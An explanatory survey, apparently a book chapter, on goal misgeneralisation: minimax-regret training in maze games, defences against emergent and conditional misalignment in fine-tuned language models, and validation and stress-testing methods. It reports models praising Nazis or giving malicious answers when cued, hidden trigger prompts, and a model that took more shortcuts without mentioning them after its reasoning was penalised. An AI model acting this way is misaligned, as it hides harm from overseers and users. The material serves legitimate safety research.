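Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of V over a fixed distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective can fail to determine which goal the policy learns, even if a few levels expose the proxy. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels expose the proxy, and training finds a policy whose average V is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each level that exposes it and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may return this policy.

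For example, if 1% of the training levels expose the proxy, an agent that pursues it has an average loss of at most 0.01 in training. If 90% of levels expose it when the agent is in use, and the agent loses more than 0.5 on each of them, its average loss is more than 0.45.

The alternative objective is minimax regret:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where G(π; Λ) is the average regret over a distribution of levels Λ, which an adversary chooses to make the regret as high as possible. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum earns within ε of the best possible reward on every distribution of levels. The proof takes two steps:

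1. The regret on the levels that the agent meets in use cannot be higher than the regret on the adversary's levels, which is at most ε above the minimum.
2. The minimum is zero. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can do as well as possible in every level.

The objective resembles group DRO but doesn't require group labels. Using regret instead of reward also gives the adversary no incentive to choose impossible levels. Those levels have the lowest reward, but their regret is zero because even the best policy earns nothing in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an objective based on the lowest reward can allow goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

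The guarantee also depends on the developer being able to train the agent in the levels that expose the proxy, and on the reward being correct in those levels.

The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. Cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. The team varied the share of training levels that exposed the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels designed to expose it.

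They compared minimax regret with domain randomisation, which draws new training levels from a fixed distribution and is a standard way to train robots in simulators. In the cheese-in-the-corner and Keys and Chests environments, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of training levels exposed the proxy. In the cheese-on-a-dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked for Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

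No practical algorithm finds the adversary's best choice exactly, so the team tried two approximations. One keeps a collection of levels in which the agent has recently had high regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes similar levels by applying small random edits to those. In the experiment with the cheese in the corner, both prevented goal misgeneralisation when only 1% of levels exposed the proxy, and some versions worked with even fewer such levels.

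The most successful version used edits and calculated the best possible result in each level exactly. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero that the team tested. In most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best result, so the team also estimated regret as

(highest reward ever achieved in the level) − (recent average reward in the level).

This regret estimate failed in Keys and Chests. If an agent could earn 1 in a level but always earns 0.2, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is 0.8. In the levels that revealed the agent's proxy goal, chests were scarce and the agent rarely achieved a high reward by chance, so the adversary did not select them. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than domain randomisation.

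Both approximations also had difficulty when levels that exposed the proxy were extremely rare, because they had to find one before they could train on it repeatedly. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that exposed the proxy. When the team allowed edits that could, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, this choice supplied the variation that the training levels lacked, and the method prevented goal misgeneralisation even if no level in the original distribution exposed the proxy.

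## Do these remedies work when language models are fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Harmful behaviour across many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

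A held-out set of coding tasks would not have shown whether the model had learned "write insecure code" or "be malicious", because both lead to the same answers when every request is for code. Distinguishing the two requires asking the model about something other than code. Similarly, "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in CoinRun.

### Why the harm spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

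Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One of the 2.1 million features stood out. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They conclude that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious one more prominent because this helps the model predict those answers. The model then takes on the character's other habits as well.

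The broad rule also seems to be easier to learn. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model can become generally misaligned through a smaller weight change than it needs to become misaligned in only one field. A general preference for small changes would then favour the wrong rule, as the L2 penalty favoured the wall in the coin example.

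Changing the learning rate during training does not seem to help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried several schedules while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. None produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar training loss.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Since the original model behaves well, a developer can penalise the fine-tuned one for departing from it. Kaczér and colleagues minimise

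ℓ(θ) + λ·KL(θ, θ₀),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, θ the weights in training and θ₀ the original weights. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two models give the possible next words probabilities p and q, it is

Σ p·log(p/q),

which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

They calculate the penalty on the fine-tuning examples themselves, and the coin example shows the weakness of doing so. Replace the KL divergence with a squared difference, and let p₀ be the starting model's answer on the training picture. Training then minimises (p − 1)² + λ·(p − p₀)², which gives

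p − p₀ = (1 − p₀)/(1 + λ).

Each weight moves 1/(1 + λ) times as far as it would without the penalty. With λ = 1, the model learns half as much about the coin and half as much about the wall, so the penalty limits how much the model learns without favouring either rule.

A related penalty adds λ·‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖² to the loss, where x contains the network's internal activity at every fifth layer for all the words in the example.

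### Adding or removing a direction

Other remedies target the bad behaviour more directly. To make a persona vector, developers ask a model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. They average the internal activity h while it answers and subtract the helpful average from the evil one. During fine-tuning, they add the resulting vector e to the model's activity at one layer:

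h → h + α·e.

Adding the vector during training already makes the bad answers more likely, so the weights don't have to change as much in that direction to fit them. The developers remove the vector after training.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Inoculation Adapters*, it removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from the model's activity during training. For a single direction u of length 1, that means

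h → h − (h·u)·u.

The model then can't use the concept to fit the training examples. Developers have to identify the concept in advance for either method.

### Choosing examples to mix in

A developer can also add examples of good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues mixed harmless requests and answers from a general dataset into the bad data. Random examples helped, but results were better with examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does.

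They gave each example the score

s = (L_mis − L_al)/(L_al + ε),

where L is a model's average loss per word of the answer. L_al comes from the aligned model, and L_mis is an average over several deliberately misaligned ones. The small constant ε stops short, very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the method is known as selection by perplexity gap. Ignoring ε, an example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 2.2 and 2.0 scores 0.1.

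High-scoring examples are the ones that a malicious persona would fit worst. Like the picture with the wall erased, they stop the two rules from fitting the training data equally well. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the data that the team was trying to defend against.

Many of the top examples were refusals of harmful requests, and training on them made the models' answers to ordinary questions less coherent. The team therefore dropped answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

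### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, keep the bad answers in the training data but change the instruction before them. They demonstrated this on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally learned to use both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, though still often in capitals.

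The explanation resembles the one for persona vectors. The instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. The instruction doesn't account for the capital letters, so the model learns to use them as a general habit.

For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the broad misalignment that came from fine-tuning on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The instruction's meaning mattered, since a similar prompt without any mention of bad behaviour had no such effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against speaking Spanish.

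### What each remedy prevented and what it cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared five kinds of remedy on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on bad examples about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 from each field. To measure emergent misalignment, they asked general questions and had a language model rate the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

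They also wanted the models to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. A remedy that prevented all learning would prevent emergent misalignment too, but it would be useless to customers. They therefore checked whether the models still gave bad answers in the field they were trained on, and whether they could learn two harmless tasks: algebra with the meanings of the usual operators swapped, and answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

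The first three columns below are averages over the four fields, and all figures are percentages:

| Remedy | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, field of training | Incoherent, general questions | Algebra with swapped operators, hardest level | Faroese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Distance between features | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
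| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Random safe examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Safe examples chosen by perplexity gap | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

The feature penalty had almost no effect. The KL penalty prevented most emergent misalignment, but it also roughly halved the narrow behaviour and stopped the model from learning the swapped operators. The original model assigns those answers very low probability, so fitting them means moving far from it, which the penalty discourages. The KL penalty did not harm results on Faroese, and it is unclear how often it would interfere with a real customer's task.

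The persona vector was the most effective remedy on general questions, but it sharply lowered accuracy in reinforcement learning. Without any remedy, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the persona vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38.3%. It reached 87.7% with the KL penalty and 91.3% with 5% of random safe examples.

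Safe examples chosen by perplexity gap worked best overall, though they amounted to only 5% of the training set. They cut emergent misalignment by 94% on average, without measurably weakening the narrow behaviour, and lowered performance on Faroese by at most about a point. They probably did better than a KL penalty because that penalty discourages all change, whereas the chosen examples penalise one particular explanation of the data and leave the model free to learn everything else.

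Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Inoculation prompting worked better on a 32-billion-parameter model than the table suggests, though it interfered with the narrow behaviour in that model.

Riché and colleagues object to comparisons in which the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted behaviour is general, because any method that stops a model from generalising will look good. In their own tests, both behaviours generalised. One model had to learn to speak French from harmful advice about extreme sports without becoming misaligned. Across nine such tasks, a KL penalty did worst of the four existing methods, even though they chose the best of three strengths for each task. They had applied the penalty to neutral text unrelated to the task, where it discouraged all general changes, including the wanted one. Concept ablation did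 not do especially well either. Inoculation prompting and persona vectors offered the best compromises of the four.

### Preparing the model before fine-tuning

Pretraining can make one rule easier to learn than another, and O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use this against emergent misalignment. They invented a word for a "quarantine" mode and added it to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model that had not yet become a chat assistant. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about this mode. According to the documents, AI systems may behave badly in quarantine mode for research purposes but behave normally outside it.

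After general training as a chat assistant, the model was fine-tuned on about 18,000 examples of risky financial, medical and sporting advice. This training used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, stating that the model was in the special mode. The tests left out the word "special".

Answers were misaligned 21% of the time on new questions of the same kind and 17% of the time on broader tests, compared with 49% and 41% for a model given the same system prompts but not the documents. Harmless habits in the training data, such as answering in German, still carried over to other topics.

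Ordinary inoculation prompting gave similar results on the broader tests and led to less risky advice than the preparation did. The preparation also required careful tuning. With 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million, the broader figure was 26%, compared with 19% for the best amount in that experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that too many documents may teach the model the bad behaviour more strongly than the restriction on it. The same recipe was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion.

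One more encouraging result came from reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice. A model prepared with documents on several types of misconduct stayed well behaved outside the special mode in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested several of these remedies with prompts that resembled the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual general questions twice, once without a system prompt and once with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. That system prompt did not request anything harmful.

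| Share of insecure code in the mixture | System prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 90% | None | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost harmless. But under the coding prompt, diluting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The misaligned behaviour is as broad as before when the prompt triggers it, so the required answer format can lead the model to give a malicious answer to a question about gender roles or a wish.

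The cue can also be a topic. In another training set, made up of recipes, only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that a model can lower its training loss by changing its behaviour either in general or in particular contexts. Marty and colleagues' view of learning as compression leads to the same expectation. The short rule "be malicious" fits a dataset of insecure code, but it fits badly once the data include ordinary conversations. The slightly longer rule "be malicious when the prompt looks like a coding task" fits both the code and the conversations.

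This casts some doubt on the best method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, since it also mixes in safe data. However, that method chooses its safe examples by perplexity gap, and these may leave less conditional misalignment than random ones. Dubiński and colleagues did not test examples chosen this way, KL penalties or persona vectors.

### Cues left by inoculation

Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness, because it deliberately ties the bad behaviour to an instruction. Tan and colleagues noticed that other system prompts could bring the behaviour back. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

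In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs. Repeating that prompt in the test raised the rate to almost 100%, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer such triggers, so the results depend heavily on wording.

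O'Brien and colleagues used an invented word in their experiment so that ordinary prompts would not share its meaning and act as accidental triggers. But telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misaligned answers on the broader tests from 17% to 37%. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. These cues made no difference before the model was trained on risky advice.

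### Which variants leave less behind

Training on good data after the bad data, instead of mixing the two, left much less conditional misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment on general questions to 0.1%. After Dubiński and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41% of the model's answers under the coding prompt were still misaligned, compared with 22.3% after mixing and none for the original GPT-4o. The 0.41% was about ten times the rate without the prompt.

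Inoculation left fewer prompts that triggered misalignment when the model had written its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues instructed models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained models on those answers. When the test repeated the instruction, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers hardly helped Qwen3-32B, however.

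Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. On a similar task, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in 18.4% of answers from the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 when it was trained on answers written without reasoning first. The rate fell to 6.3% when the training answers were written after reasoning but the reasoning was deleted, and to 3.1% when the reasoning was kept. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on training on the reasoning text.

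These results may explain why Anthropic has had more success with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and reasoning. The tests behind those figures did not include the inoculation prompt. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation when training its Claude models.

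### Inoculation without a prompt

Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first train one adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone. They then freeze it, train a second adapter on the real task with the first still attached, and discard the first. As with the persona vector, this reduces the pressure on the remaining weights to learn the unwanted behaviour. Because the method uses no inoculation prompt, the model cannot learn to associate one with that behaviour.

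Riché and colleagues looked for triggers in three tasks where inoculation prompting had left some. Their test prompts included negations of the inoculation prompt, sentences that shared its structure or its keywords, and instructions related to the subject of the training data. The basic adapter added no triggers that they could detect. An automated search through many conversations didn't find any either, though they call this weak evidence.

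Adapters can also suppress behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one task, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model didn't know. An inoculation prompt telling the model to use the cipher didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably picking up the cipher.

The basic adapter suppressed more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with adjustable gates preserved more of it but left more triggers, although these were still weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. A frozen adapter with random weights had no effect, so the benefit depended on what the adapter had learned. Averaged over nine tasks, the three adapter methods offered better trade-offs than the existing remedies, but the margins of error were wide. The evidence that adapters are better than prompts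 is stronger for hidden triggers.

### When a remedy removes the error

If the bad examples stay in the training data and a recognisable cue separates them from the good ones, a model can fit all of the data by behaving badly only when it sees the cue. Ordinary conversations are consistent with this rule, just as levels with new obstacles but the coin still at the end were consistent with running right. Ruling it out requires added examples that pair the cue with good behaviour, such as safe recipes for fish or secure answers to coding requests.

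Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. They took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. Both suppressed misalignment on general questions, but the model given secure code was less likely to keep writing insecure code, while the health advice mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code.

Penalising visible signs of bad behaviour can also hide the behaviour, as happened in a small training run at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's safety work on a recent model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng (2026) quotes its safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. According to the report, a penalty that reached the model's written reasoning cut its wording about shortcuts by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took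 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Remedies that only move an error can still be worth using. A model that misbehaves only when someone asks for a Python string will do less harm than one that misbehaves everywhere, and Dubiński and colleagues don't advise developers to abandon these methods. But a developer who doesn't know that the data contained insecure code has no reason to try that prompt, so a model with hidden misalignment can get the same score on their tests as a model with none.

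## How can a bias be chosen if validation data cannot tell the candidates apart?

Developers have to decide how strong to make a penalty, which transformations to apply and when to stop training. They usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are held-out examples reserved for such choices. If those examples come from the training distribution, they can't reveal a shortcut that always works there. In the two-feature example, the model gets a perfect validation score at every strength of the unequal penalty, however much it relies on the wall.

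Sagawa and colleagues got around this by choosing their settings with group labels. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no such labels.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the choice of settings matters. Its benchmark, DomainBed, covers tasks in which the training data come from several known sources, or domains, and the model has to work in a domain it has never seen. The dataset PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A model might be trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

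They ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, hiding each domain in turn. The algorithms included ordinary training, group DRO, IRM, mixup and several methods that encourage features to have similar statistics across domains. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks.

To pick one of the 20 settings, they used three methods in parallel:

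- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of every training domain and picks the model that is most accurate on these examples. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains, measures accuracy on the omitted one, and repeats this for each domain. The setting with the best average then gets a final model trained on all of them. This assumes that the known domains and the new one are random draws from the same wider population of domains.
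- Oracle selection uses labelled examples from the hidden domain itself. It assumes access that a developer normally lacks, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard it as a valid way to compare algorithms. They allowed only one look at each of the 20 models, at the end of its training.

These are average accuracies in per cent. The last two columns are for the coloured digits alone:

| Selection method | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best other algorithm, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
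| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. With training-domain validation, ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and accept that the same changes might improve some of the special methods. The word "ordinary" is slightly misleading because the baseline already included random crops, mirroring and colour changes on the photographs and drawings.

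The coloured digits show the selection problem most clearly. One of IRM's 20 settings usually produced a model that depended much less on colour, and oracle selection picked it. Training-domain validation did not, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in two of the three domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation did even worse, because with one domain hidden and another held out, each trial model trains on a single domain and IRM has no second environment to compare.

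Without the coloured digits, the three averages for ordinary training would be 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. The selection method therefore mattered little on most of the other datasets, but the oracle gained more than five points on a dataset of wildlife photographs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings is itself a learning problem, and it needs assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data.

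### Later results on the benchmark

Five years later, Yu, Li and colleagues still wrote in *ODP-Bench* (2025) that no algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. There are exceptions on particular datasets. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), Li, Wu and colleagues followed DomainBed's rules and changed the validation data as well as the training.

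One method first trains a network to identify an example's domain from its image and label. In the coloured digits, the domains differ only in how colour relates to the label, so the network has to represent colour. The method then pairs every validation image with one that has a similar representation and the opposite label. For example, it pairs a red digit labelled 1 with a red digit labelled 0. In the combined set, colour is a poor predictor of the label, and the method does not require anyone to identify colour as the shortcut.

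The hardest test reverses the colours, so that they match the opposite label 90% of the time. None of the 14 existing algorithms exceeded 10.5% accuracy on it. When Li and colleagues balanced only the validation set, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 30.7% for ordinary training and from 10.2% to 40.1% for IRM. Balancing the training data too raised ordinary training to 69.7%, close to the 75% maximum when a quarter of the labels are flipped.

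The method needs domain labels and a shortcut whose relation to the label differs between the training domains. It did not help on PACS, where it scored 84.8%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. A large version of CLIP reached 98.4% on PACS with only a new output layer, probably in part because its pretraining data included many drawings and paintings. On the coloured digits, the same model scored 52.5%, no better than a small network. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb about what pretraining can and can't correct.

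### Is in-distribution accuracy a good enough guide?

If better models on the held-out test were reliably better elsewhere too, developers could go on using that test. For many changes of distribution they are. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. The points often fell close to a straight line. R² measures how close, with 1 for a perfect fit:

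| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A fresh collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

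On newly collected CIFAR-10 data, changing the regularisation, the length of training or the number of training examples hardly ever moved models off the line that relates the held-out score to the score on the new data. It only moved them along it. A penalty that improves the held-out score then improves the score on the new data only by the amount the line predicts.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a model in which the inputs for the two labels form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has the accuracy

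Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

In the new data, the centres move to plus and minus (αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The accuracy is now

Φ( (α·θ·μ + β·θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) ).

With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given θ, so the term with Δ almost vanishes. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data should get 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% should get 87.5%. Effective robustness is the distance from this prediction:

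effective robustness = actual new accuracy − new accuracy predicted by the line.

A model with 90% on familiar data and 85% on new data would have an effective robustness of 3.5 points.

The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifier. This condition fails when the classifier has learned a shortcut, because the new data change along a direction that the classifier uses.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Strong augmentation narrowed this range considerably. On CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise, R² was only 0.44, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

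In another example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants each used. All did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their ranking there was almost unrelated to their ranking on participants from other backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.135.

### When the better score belongs to the worse model

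In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report cases where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy move in opposite directions. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, changes in the number of passes that raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals lowered it at the new one.

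These differences were small on the familiar hospitals. To see a wider range, the team also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. This made the downward trend obvious. In some networks, accuracy at the new hospital rose before it fell, peaking before accuracy at the familiar hospitals did.

Selection can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one graph, the points formed a vertical line because the held-out scores were similar while the scores at the new hospital varied widely. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out scores covers only this narrow range of held-out scores.

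They found inverse patterns of varying strength between the two scores on four of five other datasets. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a task of classifying paper abstracts from different years. On a set of yearbook portraits, it appeared only among the most accurate models. On hospital readmission prediction, the two scores mostly rose together.

A small calculation shows how one task can produce all of these patterns. Suppose a model goes by colour on a share q of the coloured digits and by shape on the rest. Colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time when the colours are mostly reversed, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. In per cent, the model's accuracies are

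familiar data: 75 + 10q; new data: 75 − 65q.

Among models that differ in q, each point gained on the held-out test comes with a loss of 6.5 points on the new data. If colour and shape both predicted the training labels perfectly, all these models would score 100% on the held-out test, and the graph would be a vertical line. If the models instead had the same low q but differed in how well they could read digits, both scores would rise together.

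So the pattern depends on how the shortcut changes in the new data and on how the compared models differ. Teney and colleagues order the cases by how much the data change. Small changes, such as new photographs collected in the old way, give a rising line. Larger changes make more features misleading, which produces the vertical and falling patterns. After an extreme change, no model does well.

Their clearest graphs come from models built to be unusual, and they admit that nobody knows how common inverse correlations are. But ordinary methods can produce the same conflict. A developer who selected by held-out score would have rejected Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced last layer, even though it did better on the worst group. The developer would usually have rejected Kumar and colleagues' linear probing too, although it did better out of distribution.

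Teney and colleagues' objection applies to DomainBed's main results, which rely on training-domain validation. It doesn't fully explain them, because the best algorithm still led ordinary training by only half a point under oracle selection, which doesn't use that validation. However, oracle selection assessed each network only at the end of training, and the length of training revealed the trade-off on Camelyon17.

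### Three kinds of stress test

The alternative to the held-out score is to test directly for the behaviour that matters. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three ways to do it:

- A stratified test splits the held-out data by some attribute and compares the scores, as with the X-rays with and without chest drains. The developer has to know which attribute matters, label it, and have enough examples of each value. In the skin-condition study, the test set had only 109 images of one skin type, too few to tell whether the models really differed on it.
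- A shifted test uses data from another distribution. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, then tried them on a type of camera absent from training. Their AUCs varied more there than on the standard test. Two copies whose stated probabilities were about equally trustworthy on all four familiar cameras differed clearly on the fifth. The developer has to foresee the change and usually has to get labels for the new data.
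- A contrastive test alters a single input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Replacing "a man" with "a woman" in the sentence-similarity task is an example. The developer has to know that the alteration shouldn't matter, but needn't know the right answer, so unlabelled inputs will do.

In the coin example, a stratified test finds nothing, because no held-out picture has a coin without a wall. A shifted test would use pictures in which the coin has moved. A contrastive test would compare the model's outputs for one picture with and without the wall. These outputs differ by 3·w2, so the test would measure exactly how much the model relies on the wall.

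Passing one stress test is poor evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and their held-out accuracies were all between 83.4% and 84.4%. On stress tests with features such as spelling mistakes, added negations and misleading word overlap, the models' rankings were mostly only weakly correlated from one test to another, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. Results depended so much on the random seed that D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model rather than its design, which means that a model retrained with a new seed has to be tested again.

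A stress test also checks only for the failures its designer suspects, so it can miss conditional misalignment in fine-tuned language models.

### Holding out a whole domain

A developer with data from several hospitals can hold out one hospital for validation without suspecting any particular shortcut. The developer needs a record of where each example came from, and the known hospitals have to differ from one another in the ways that the next hospital will differ from them. No split of the original CoinRun levels would help, because the coin is in the same place in every level.

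DomainBed gives little reason to prefer leave-one-domain-out selection to ordinary validation. Even without the coloured digits, it was slightly worse for ordinary training. It also takes more compute, since each setting needs one training run per domain.

Camelyon17 has a separate validation hospital, but Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found in *Predicting is not Understanding* that the models that did best there were usually not the ones that did best at the test hospital. Two hospitals left out of training can differ from the training hospitals in different ways.

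### Models forced to disagree

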